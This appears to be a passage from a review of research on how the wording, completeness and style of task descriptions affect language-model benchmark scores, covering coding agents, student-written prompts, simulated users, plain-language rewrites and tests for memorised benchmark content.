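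This work built on their comparison of real requests with SWE-bench descriptions, covered in the first section. They had started with 1,589 opening messages and discarded 871, mostly because a language model had written the text (542) or a software tool had inserted it (273). GPT-5.4 then sorted the content of the remaining requests and the benchmark descriptions into a few kinds of information.

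| Information in the description | Real requests | Benchmark descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the fault | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software environment, such as version numbers | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fixes: additional information, such as links | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature requests: additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

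Almost every real request and benchmark description stated the problem itself, but 64% of the real requests contained nothing else, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark descriptions. The real requests were also more casual, and about half were commands, while 89% of the benchmark descriptions were mainly statements. The two groups did not differ consistently in how certain the writer sounded or in the use of the first person.

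To build versions with any combination of contents, Kim and colleagues needed descriptions that contained every kind of information, but only 302 did. Another 101 lacked only the software environment, which the researchers took from the container in which the tests run. After an audit of the rewrites, 381 tasks remained, of which 192 were bug fixes and 189 were feature requests. Each task is a set of descriptions that share the same code and tests.

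GPT-5.4 rewrote every part in the style most common among real users: casual, confident, phrased as a command and not in the first person. It had to keep code, error messages, version numbers, file paths and "other technical content exactly as-is". One finished request, for the plotting library Matplotlib, begins "Fix interactive SpanSelector forcing the axes limits to include 0." It reads like a chat message, but understanding it still requires knowing what a SpanSelector is.

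### Results under realistic requests

For the main comparison, each task received one short description. About three quarters contained only the problem and the rest added more information, in the same proportions as the real requests. The descriptions averaged 1,417 characters, close to the real requests' 1,427. Seven models worked on the original and the new, realistic descriptions with the same simple agent program, three times each. The changes are in percentage points.

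| Model | Original | Realistic | Change | Bug fixes only | Feature requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
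| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

All seven models did worse, by 6.4 points on average. Scores fell 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Six of the seven also cost about 6% more to run, so they seem to have searched the code a little longer without making up for the missing information.

The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. The other 19 of the 21 pairs of models kept their order. Kim and colleagues report that MiMo V2.5 Pro gained 3.7 points on Qwen3.7 Plus (95% interval +0.7 to +7.3, p = 0.040) when a task counts as solved if at least two of its three runs succeeded. The gain is only 1.5 points in the table's average scores. The p-value also isn't adjusted for the choice of one pair out of 21, so the evidence for this swap is weak. The swap still matters to buyers because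 Qwen3.7 Plus cost about two and a half times as much per task and had no measurable advantage on realistic requests.

### Tone against missing facts

To find out what caused the fall, Kim and colleagues tested four of the models, two from DeepSeek and two from the MiMo family, on a series of versions. The first restyled version kept all the information, and each later version left out one more kind of information. These are average scores calculated from the published results.

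| Description | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 56.2% | 44.2% |
| Casual wording, all information | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| Without additional information | 54.5% | 43.1% |
| Also without the software environment | 55.2% | – |
| Also without the steps to reproduce | 54.4% | – |
| Problem only | 46.4% | 39.6% |

On average, a casual tone by itself left the bug-fix score unchanged (0.0 points) and lowered the feature-request score by 1.8 points. None of the eight comparisons, one for each model and type of task, was statistically significant. The rewriter had clearly changed the style, since two people who compared versions without knowing which was which judged the restyled one more casual in 82% of cases and more like a command in 97%.

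The result is firmer for bug fixes than for feature requests. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 95% interval for the effect of tone ran from −4.3 to +1.1 points on bug fixes, but from −8.8 to +3.6 on feature requests, so a moderate loss on feature requests is still possible. Kim and colleagues removed information only from the casual versions, so their experiment can't show whether tone and missing facts interact.

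Information about the desired behaviour mattered far more than tone. Removing it from bug reports lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, a significant drop for all four models. Removing additional information, the environment, and the steps to reproduce lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, and MiMo V2.5 improved when the environment was removed. The order of removal doesn't explain the difference. When Kim and colleagues added the desired behaviour to five different combinations of the other information, the scores of the two DeepSeek models rose by 6.4 to 10.4 points.

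For feature requests, the corresponding item is the motivation, which explains what is currently wrong or missing. Removing it lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant only for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 7.1 points. The shorter versions probably did less harm for feature requests because the problem statement already describes the wanted behaviour.

Part of the large effect for bug fixes may come from how the benchmark defines success. Many of the tasks are from SWE-bench Pro, which supplies each issue with a list of requirements specifying the behaviour that the hidden tests will check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the description before sorting it, so much of the list probably counted as desired behaviour. Without it, a model may write a sensible repair that the tests reject, as with the invented date program.

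A smaller experiment gave a different result for desired behaviour. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, 2026) labelled the content of 441 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, which lacks such lists. They picked the 65 reports that contained every kind of information they were studying, made versions with different kinds removed, and ran three models three times on each version. They report odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a bug that an agent would otherwise fix 60% of the time, their estimates work out as follows.

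| Removed from the report | Odds ratio | New chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour and steps to reproduce | 0.82 | 55% |
| Location of the fault in the code | 0.78 | 54% |
| Suggested fix | 0.65 | 49% |
| Location and suggested fix | 0.42 | 39% |
| All of the above | 0.38 | 36% |

The first two effects were not significant, but an experiment with 65 reports could have missed sizeable effects. The interval for the first runs from 0.56 to 1.21, which for the same report corresponds to anything from 46% to 64%. Bruno and colleagues removed the expected behaviour from reports that still suggested a fix, and a model can often infer the expected behaviour from the fix. In both their experiment and RealSWE, some kinds of information helped much more than others. These results also make a high benchmark score harder to interpret, because 19% of the 441 reports suggested a fix in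 words and 9% suggested one in code.

### Technical terms and stronger models

RealSWE shows that coding models handle a casual tone well. It does not test plain language, because the rewriter kept every technical term it could recognise. A user who writes "the selection tool on the chart" instead of "SpanSelector" might get a worse result. In the experiment by Bruno and colleagues, removing both the location of the fault and the suggested fix hurt performance much more than removing either one alone. Technical names often indicate where the fault is, so replacing them could have a similar effect, though none of these studies measured this.

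The seven models also exclude the strongest ones of the time. Kim and colleagues name GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as missing. A stronger model might guess the desired behaviour more often, or its score might drop more because it solves more tasks that depend on exact instructions. *UserSWE* (2026) covers eleven newer agents and suggests that agents do differ. It groups tasks by whether the first message states the symptom precisely or only as an impression. The gap between the groups ranged from 0.268 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.088 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The groups contain different tasks, so an agent's gap partly reflects differences in task difficulty. Comparing gaps between agents removes that problem only if the harder tasks lower every agent's score by about the same amount.

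All 381 task families come from descriptions that contain every kind of information, whereas the average benchmark description contains about three kinds, out of a possible five for a bug fix. Shortening these descriptions therefore removed more information than shortening a typical issue would. The selected tasks were also harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them in the original wording, compared with 63.0% of the excluded tasks.

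### Descriptions with deliberate flaws

Some researchers study missing information by deliberately damaging task descriptions. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) used two older sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (974). GPT-4 wrote three flawed versions of each description: one omitted a condition, one was ambiguous, and one gave conflicting instructions. Five researchers judged 85% of these versions natural and found the intended flaw in 93%, and the team repaired the others by hand. The table shows averages over the study's seven models, calculated from the published scores.

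| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% |

Larbi and colleagues summarise the falls in score as 20 to 40 points, but Qwen2.5 32B's score on HumanEval fell by 77.5 points when the descriptions were contradictory. That fall is weak evidence about a model's ability, because when a description demands two incompatible things, the tests accept only the one in the original, and a model that follows the other fails. The models also had trouble recognising flawed descriptions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between −0.10 and 0.47 at telling clear descriptions from unclear ones. All seven models are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

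In one published example, the original problem asks for the volume of a triangular prism. The ambiguous version describes a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the model wrote a function for the area of a triangle. The phrase uses only everyday words, but it no longer asks clearly for a volume. A faithful plain-language version might be "A solid block has two identical triangles as its ends. Given the base and height of the triangle and the length of the block, how much space does the block fill?" If the model failed on the ambiguous version and passed on the faithful one, the failure would be due to the lost information rather than the plain words.

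### When a vaguer description helps

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with that team, later tested whether such falls depend on the benchmark. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* compared HumanEval, whose descriptions average 231 characters, with 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which repeat much of their information in prose, a list of limits and worked examples. GPT-5 mini made three kinds of change to the descriptions, and ten models answered each version once. The figures are average changes in score, in percentage points.

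| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One condition removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer vocabulary | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing errors and damaged formatting | −1.5 | −0.4 |

The vaguer vocabulary included new names for functions and variables. Based on the published HumanEval scores, rewording the description alone accounted for an average of 3.9 points of the 7.1-point loss, and changing the names accounted for the other 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4, the whole loss came from changing the names.

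One of the contest problems shows why repeating information helps a model. It asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. For *n* = 5 and *k* = 4, the best choice is 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, which sum to 18. The version with a condition removed omits "distinct positive", so negative numbers could make the sum arbitrarily low and the problem has no answer. But the description still includes the example with the answer 18, from which a model can work out the missing rule. The vaguer version changes "integers" to "numbers". Strictly, this also leaves the problem without an answer, because fractions could bring the sum arbitrarily close to zero. So a change meant to affect only vocabulary also removed a condition, and the model may again have recovered it from the example.

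The small score changes on LiveCodeBench are the net result of many gains and losses on individual problems. With vaguer vocabulary, the average model failed 43 problems that it had previously solved and solved 41 that it had failed. Akli and colleagues argue that the gains occur because certain words, names and limits lead a model towards a memorised but unsuitable solution, and vaguer text removes these false clues. They classified one model's gains for each kind of change to the description.

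| Change and model | Suggested reason for the gain | Share of gains |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer vocabulary, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (52 gains) | New variable names prevented recall of a wrong solution | 27% |
| | General terms led to a more suitable method | 27% |
| | A new function name led to a different program | 13% |
| | Looser description of the method allowed a simpler one | 10% |
| | Rewording the input format corrected how the program read its input | 10% |
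| | A condition became clearer | 8% |
| | Unclear or chance | 6% |
| One condition removed, Claude Sonnet 4 (54 gains) | The condition had prompted the wrong way of reading the input | 39% |
| | It had suggested an unsuitable method | 35% |
| | It had encouraged a faulty optimisation | 17% |
| | No identifiable reason | 7% |
| | It had resembled a memorised wrong solution | 2% |

In one case, a problem describes *N* countries, each with its own currency. A person holds some of each, can exchange currency 1 for currency 2, currency 2 for currency 3, and so on, and wants as much of the last currency as possible. The right method starts with currency 1, so that everything gained in one exchange is available for the next. The model started with the last exchange instead. With three currencies and one-for-one exchanges, a person who holds only two units of currency 1 should end up with two units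 of currency 3. The model's method gives none, because it tries to exchange currency 2 before the person has any. The vaguer version replaced countries with "entities" and currency with a "resource", and the model wrote the correct program. Akli and colleagues suggest that the word "currency" evoked a financial habit of working backwards through a chain of conversions.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Each model answered each wording once, with randomness off, so there is no baseline for how often results change by chance, and chance alone would produce a nearly even split between gains and losses. Akli and colleagues rely on agreement between models. With vaguer vocabulary, 69 problems went from wrong to right for at least two of the ten models. But the models had 411 such gains in total, and if these had fallen at random across the 1,055 problems, roughly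 60 problems would have improved for two or more models. With a condition removed, 27 problems improved for at least two models, and chance would give about 30. Akli and colleagues also found that gains outnumbered losses by more than three to one on these problems, which is unsurprising because they had selected the problems for showing gains.

The model in the first half of the table had the best balance of the ten models under vaguer vocabulary, with 52 gains and 35 losses. The shortcut for McNemar's test gives 17²/87, or 3.3, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Akli and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and call for controlled experiments. For the currency problem, such an experiment could change only that one word and run both versions at least 20 times.

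## Plain wording from real and simulated users

A rewriter that produces a plain-language version works from the technical description, while a person without specialist training has only a problem and the words they know for it. The person may also not know which details matter, so their description can differ from the rewriter's in more than vocabulary.

### How well models imitate non-specialists

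Search queries from people and models can be compared fairly cleanly, because both can start from the same information. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, used 100 search topics, each with a short story about someone who needs information. For an existing collection, 263 people had read these stories and typed 10,835 queries. Eight language models then wrote 77,004 more. In one story, a friend is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which included medical terms that appeared neither in the story nor in any human query. People would usually learn these terms from the search results.

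Ma and colleagues flagged such terms automatically and found them in 97 of the 100 topics. The flagged terms made up 7.4% of the meaningful terms in the models' queries. People who checked a sample agreed with about 68% of the flags, which suggests a true share of about 5%. The share may be lower still in ordinary use, because the 7.4% covers all five prompts, and two of them deliberately gave the models material from relevant documents. But such terms appeared under every prompt, including one that told the models to avoid unsupported terms.

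A rewriter could make the same mistake with a benchmark. If it restates a medical question in a patient's voice but includes a term only a doctor would use, the model being tested gets a hint that no patient would give.

Telling a model to write casually does not make it write like a person. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to play a user who is brief, spreads information over several messages and makes occasional typing errors. They also trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on the users' side of about 344,000 real chats. A detector of machine-written text gave real users' messages an average 90% likelihood of being human, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

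The two simulated users then worked through 65 mathematics and programming tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Wording alone can't explain this 17-point gap, because UserLM-8b also gave the assistant less of the original task and far more often added its own demands (43.8% against 1.1%), such as avoiding certain built-in functions.

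Simulated customers also tend to make agents look better than they are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents handling customer-service tasks succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers were wordy and polite, and they gave all the relevant information at the start.

Models also add information when they rewrite what people have typed. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) took real chats in which the user was dissatisfied and had a model improve the message that led to the poor answer. When GPT-4o both rewrote and answered the message, the new answer was judged better than the original in 73% to 87% of cases, depending on the type of request. GPT-4o was also the judge, although human judges gave consistent results. The rewriting model often had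 to assume what the user wanted, so a polished version of a vague request is a different request. A model's score on the polished version is weak evidence of how it would have handled the original.

### Prompts that beginning programmers wrote

For *StudentEval*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,749 prompts from 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students worked on 48 problems like those in their course. They saw the first line of a function and a few examples of its inputs and outputs, but not the expert's description, so they could not copy its wording. Each student described in English what the function should do, and OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, wrote the program. If it failed the tests, the student could try again or move on.

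The published counts cover 637 first attempts by students, of which 187 (29%) worked. Another 185 problems were solved on a later try, bringing the total to 58%. For every problem, Codex had produced a working program from an expert's description. The comparison is not quite fair, because the experts knew the intended solution, while the students had to work out the task from examples and may sometimes have misunderstood it.

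Babe and colleagues then gave the prompts to five other models, which wrote 200 programs for each prompt. The table shows the share of correct programs for three of the models. The columns separate the students' first prompts into those that had worked with Codex and those that had not.

| Model | First prompts that failed with Codex | First prompts that worked with Codex | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
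| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.9% | 44.8% | 48.1% |
| StarCoderBase | 7.8% | 65.3% | 30.4% |
| SantaCoder | 2.1% | 30.9% | 17.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 18 points higher than StarCoderBase on HumanEval, where experts wrote the descriptions, but 20 points lower on the student prompts that had worked with Codex. Models may therefore rank differently on expert prompts than on beginners' prompts. But the two sets also contain different problems, and prompts that worked with Codex may suit some models better than others.

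Luck affected the students' results too. Nearly 10% of the successful prompts worked less than a fifth of the time when run repeatedly on the smaller models, compared with under 3% on the larger ones. One student asked for every other letter of each word to be capitalised, starting with the first letter in words of odd length and the second in words of even length. People can follow this easily, but StarCoderBase generated at least seven programs from it that each behaved differently.

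Prompts that contained "return" or "list", the standard terms in Python, succeeded more often than those that did not. That fits the idea that beginners fail because they lack the vocabulary, but students who know the right terms may also describe the task better in other ways.

### Missing content and unskilled phrasing

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, used the same prompts to test the two explanations separately. To test vocabulary, they marked every reference to 12 programming concepts in 953 prompts, then swapped one term at a time for another that students commonly used, such as "whole numbers" for "integers", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B each wrote 200 programs before and after every swap.

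Of the 65 substitutions, 28 made a statistically reliable difference to at least one model's success rate, and nearly all of those lowered it. The effects were mostly small. Some of the harmful substitutions also changed the task. In Python, a "set" is a different type of data from a "list", and replacing "return" with "print" asks the program to display a value instead of passing it on. Replacing a student's unusual term with the standard one produced no reliable gains. Poor vocabulary therefore seems to accompany weak prompts but not to be the main reason they fail.

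This is one of the few experiments that change only the technical terms in text that non-experts wrote. But it swaps one concept at a time, and the median prompt contained three technical terms. A plain-language version would replace and explain all of them, which could have a larger effect.

Lucchetti and colleagues studied content by listing the facts, or clues, that a description of each problem needs. One problem asks for a grocery bill with tax. Six cartons of eggs at $0.99, one carton of milk at $1.49 and two loaves at $3.50 cost $14.43, and 7% tax makes it $15.4401, but the test expects 15.44. One student correctly described the multiplication, the addition and the tax, and the program failed. It passed after the student added that the result should be shortened to two decimal places. Neither description used technical vocabulary for the calculation.

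Final prompts with every clue succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% for those missing at least one. Students who got stuck usually reworded what they had already written. Of the 44 attempts that escaped a cycle of repeated failures, 33 added a clue or more detail and 7 made only a trivial edit.

The clue analysis is weaker evidence about causes than the word substitutions, because nobody removed or added clues at random. Students who included every clue may have been better at prompting generally. The researchers also drew up the clue lists partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, so some of the correlation between clues and success comes from how the lists were made.

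Complete, plain prompts sometimes failed too. One was for a function that totals the mass of all planets in a dictionary, a Python collection that pairs names with values, by adding an entry "if the key is a planet". The dictionary was also named `planets`, which gave the ordinary word a second, technical meaning. The model wrote code that checked whether each key was in the dictionary, which is always true.

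These results come from Codex and the Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and newer models may guess more of what beginners leave out. The students were novices who had completed a programming course, so their prompts don't show how people with no programming training write.

### When people talk to the model

Benchmarks give a model a complete question and take one answer, whereas people in a conversation decide what to ask, whether to follow up and whether to believe the reply. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured the effect of this difference in *ChatBench*, using 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios. Online participants saw a question, discussed it freely with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, and then chose an answer. The researchers also asked the models each question directly 50 times.

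When models had to reply with only a letter, their scores differed from those of people using them by an average of 21 points across subjects and models. When the models could answer freely, the average difference was 10 points, so about half the apparent gap came from the answer format alone. With free answers, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B when the models worked alone, but only 5 to 9 points higher when people used them.

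Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, with the person restating the question almost exactly and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always solved alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of them, so the person must have rejected or overlooked it. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69%, the person's first real message did not closely restate the question. People often asked something related but different, or left out a fact that a mathematics problem needed.

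Wording is therefore only one of several possible causes of the gap. A person can omit information, ask a different question, stop before the model has answered or ignore a correct reply. Interaction can also help. Among participants who first tried a question alone, using the chatbot corrected 54% of wrong answers and made 10% of right ones wrong. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers could give the model both a participant's first message and a version in the same style that adds the missing facts.

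Even with the question on their screens, participants wrote differently from a model playing the same role. When GPT-4o simulated the participants, its results overestimated how well people would do. After the researchers trained it on real conversations, the correlation between its results and people's rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, which still left much of the variation between questions unexplained.

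### Replacing technical terms in specialist fields

*From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, August 2025) comes closer to comparing technical and plain wording. Its test contains 50 multiple-choice questions on undergraduate thermodynamics. For the 33 without diagrams, GPT-4o wrote variants with colloquial terms, spelling errors or less clear sentences, each at two levels of severity, and then answered every version ten times.

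| Change | Original | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical terms replaced | 52% | 53% | 49% |
| Spelling and punctuation damaged | 52% | 52% | 41% |
| Clarity reduced | 52% | 40% | 43% |

Geißler and colleagues conclude that models can often recover the meaning of a replaced term from context. The changes in score, a gain of 1 point or a loss of 3, are small compared with the run-to-run error of about 1.5 points on each score. But as in DPrivBench, that error doesn't account for the choice of questions, and with only 33 questions, a real effect of 5 or 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

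The published example also shows that the replacements changed the physics. The original asks which process of an ideal gas has no change in internal energy or enthalpy (two measures of the gas's energy) and a negative total change in Gibbs energy (ΔG) for the gas and its surroundings. Gibbs energy can fall even though energy itself is conserved. In the severe version, the last condition becomes "the energy change overall is negative for everything", which is impossible if taken literally, because the total energy of a gas and its surroundings cannot fall. The severe version also drops the word "ideal". A model could still pick the expected answer by recognising the pattern of the question, so a stable score doesn't show that the plain version kept the original meaning. DeepSeek-R1 did much better than GPT-4o in the study, solving 88% of the same questions.

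*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (November 2026) compares much newer models' diagnoses of cases described in six patient registers, some further from standard wording than others. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the six registers.

| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5–98.2% | 98.4–99.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9–99.1% | 98.0–98.9% |
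| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7–97.8% | 97.2–97.7% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0–95.8% | 93.9–95.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3–94.0% | 92.2–94.3% |

Accuracy did not fall steadily as the wording moved away from the standard. The researchers had set a margin of 3 points for calling two registers equivalent, and the largest difference was 2.67. In five comparisons involving Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol, the 95% interval extended up to 1.83 points beyond the margin, so the effect for those two models could be slightly larger than the margin. As in EngTrace, the strongest models solved nearly every problem, so wording might still matter on harder problems.

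*MedDialBench* (2026) tested how accurately five models diagnosed simulated patients by questioning them. Accuracy did not fall when patients expressed themselves badly but gave the same amount of information. It fell by 19 to 31 points when patients invented information, and by about 10 points on average when they withheld the most. Simulated patients may choose medically useful facts more reliably than sick people would, so the study may understate the harm of poor expression.

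*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), an audit of 20 cases, found that Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed 80% correctly in standard English and 65% in Nigerian Pidgin, while a second model, NatLAS, fell from 85% to 55%. Llama's drop is a net loss of only three diagnoses, too few to be significant in a paired test. Pidgin is also a language in its own right, so the audit tested a change of language rather than simpler English.

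### Imitated writing styles

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* covers a wider range of styles. It combines 100 short character descriptions with 12 attributes, such as age, native language and education, to make 1,200 personas. The rewriter rephrased questions from benchmarks of reading comprehension, common sense and data-science coding in the personas' styles, and also put each question into standard American English. Comparing a persona's version with the standard rewrite, instead of the original, separates the effect of style from the effect of rewriting.

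Across ten models, the best and worst quarters of the personas differed by an average of 20 percentage points on reading, 11 on common sense and 28 on coding, though these figures may be relative changes. Qwen3 32B, the example with absolute scores, fell from 0.14 to 0.12 on the reading benchmark's similarity scale, from 78% to 73% on common sense and from 18% to 12% on coding. Some gap between the best and worst of 1,200 personas would appear by chance, but the same personas tended to do badly with different models on reading (correlation 0.84) and, less strongly, on coding (0.44). On common sense, the correlation was only 0.07.

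Personas with high scores tended to use academic and technical language at about a first-year university reading level. Those with low scores wrote simpler sentences at a middle-school level and expressed more doubt. This is one of the few results that suggest plainer text might lower scores, but the design cannot confirm it because the simpler versions may have lost information despite the checks, and the added doubt may have made some facts less clear. The reading benchmark also compares replies with the original answer, so a correct reply that uses the plainer words of the rewritten passage can score lower.

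The styles reflect a model's idea of how different people write. Nine of the 14 personas that did worst most consistently were described as "less than high school-educated", but nobody checked whether people with that education write this way. The researchers warn against treating the personas as real groups.

### Features of questions linked to errors

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, compared different questions instead of different wordings of one question. They used a model to label 369,837 questions from 13 existing datasets for 17 features, such as vagueness, rare words or belonging to a specialist domain. They then estimated how each feature was related to GPT-4o's errors.

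| Feature of the question | Odds ratio for a higher error category | A 20% risk would become |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 37% |
| Complex clauses | 1.76 | 31% |
| Rare words | 1.10 | 22% |
| Specialist domain | 1.00 | 20% |

The last column converts the odds ratios into an example, with the other features held constant. Vague questions were much more likely to go wrong. On average, specialist questions were not, but the effect of a specialist domain varied between datasets.

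For the error measure, GPT-4o wrote six paraphrases of each question and answered those instead of the original. The number of wrong answers determined the question's error category. Vague questions are harder to paraphrase faithfully, so part of the link between vagueness and errors may come from inaccurate paraphrases. An automatic similarity check reduced this problem but could not rule it out.

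The comparison also cannot show the effect of rewording a question. Specialist questions differ from other questions in subject and difficulty as well as vocabulary, so a harder subject could hide a benefit of precise terms. A null result for specialist questions could therefore occur whether technical wording helps, hurts or makes no difference.

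## Whether a drop shows that the test was memorised

Taking a lower score on paraphrased questions as evidence of contamination requires two assumptions. The first is that a model has to recognise a question to recall its memorised answer. The second is that new wording makes a question harder to recognise but no harder to solve. If both hold, paraphrasing should lower a score only if memorisation had inflated it.

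Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems without recalling the answers, and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of all the problems. It gets that quarter right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 70%. If rewording blocks all recall, the score drops to 60%, and the 10-point fall equals the amount by which memorisation inflated the score.

The same fall can occur without any memorisation, because faulty or unclear rewrites also lower scores. A contaminated model's score may not drop at all if the model recognises the reworded problem, has trained on a reworded copy, or has memorised a method instead of an answer. EngTrace's nearly unchanged scores don't rule out memorised methods.

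The rewritten mathematics problems in RePro, which have new answers, show how changing a task can lower scores. Zhou and colleagues checked which changes went with larger falls in accuracy. The amount of change to the text, its length and the size of its numbers made almost no difference. Falls were slightly larger where the new problem needed a longer solution or formal proof, so some of the rewritten problems were probably harder.

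### Six models on reworded MMLU questions

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on about 100 MMLU questions from six subject areas. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once as a paraphrase in entirely different wording and once in an indirect form that described the key subjects instead of naming them. For example, the indirect form of a question about the Treaty of Versailles might refer to "the 1919 treaty that ended the war between Germany and the Allies".

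| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The average fell by 5.1 points with paraphrasing and 7.0 points with indirect descriptions. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that a substantial part of MMLU performance comes from recognising memorised content.

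The reported average on the original wording is 61.5%, but a breakdown of the same results by subject gives 66.0%, which would make the falls 9.6 and 11.5 points. The discrepancy probably comes from the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Every other model score in the table corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 96, but those two do not, so they may come from a different set of questions. If 66.0% is right, the two models averaged about 69% on the original wording instead of 56%, and GPT-4o's apparent gain from paraphrasing was probably a loss.

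DeepSeek-R1's score is also odd, since guessing would give 25%. In a separate test, the models had to fill in a missing word or a missing wrong answer from MMLU questions. DeepSeek-R1 never gave the exact text, but 76.6% of its replies contained about half or more of the words in the missing option. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a kind of memorisation that stores ideas without their wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program mishandled the model's long reasoning, since a long reply would rarely match a short answer exactly but would often contain many of its words.

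To connect the drops to contamination, Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 other MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. They argue that the subjects with the largest drops, law and ethics at 19.8 points each, are also heavily contaminated.

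The match between contamination rates and falls in score is weaker than it sounds. For law, the researchers cite the rate for professional accounting, and for ethics, the rates for philosophy and moral disputes. Science and mathematics had the highest rate of any category (18.1%), but scores on the three subjects tested from it fell by only 5.1 to 13.5 points. The researchers also left the searched questions out of the paraphrase experiment, so no question has both a contamination label and a measured fall. Comparing the falls on questions found online with those on other questions would have been a more direct test.

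The indirect form has another weakness as a test of memory: the model must work out which treaty the question means before it can answer. This extra step can lower the score even of a model that has never seen the question. The indirect form isn't a plain-language version either, since a riddle-like description may be harder to follow than the treaty's name.

### Two small models on school science questions

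Navarro Carranza tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, and the answer options stayed the same.

| Model answering | Questions | Original | Reworded | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 300 easy | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 299 hard | 89% | 83% | 7 points |
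| Mistral 7B | 300 easy | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Mistral 7B | 299 hard | 75% | 69% | 6 points |

Drops this large on 300 questions are probably not due to chance, but faulty rewrites could explain all of them. The automatic checks required only that a rewrite was not empty, differed from the original and was not much shorter. None compared meanings, and Navarro Carranza found rewrites that had added or lost information. If every faulty rewrite led to a wrong answer, faults in about 7% to 12% of rewrites would be enough to produce the whole effect. Human reviewers have found similar rates in sets that passed much stricter checks. Navarro Carranza did not look for the questions in training data and presents contamination only as a possible cause.

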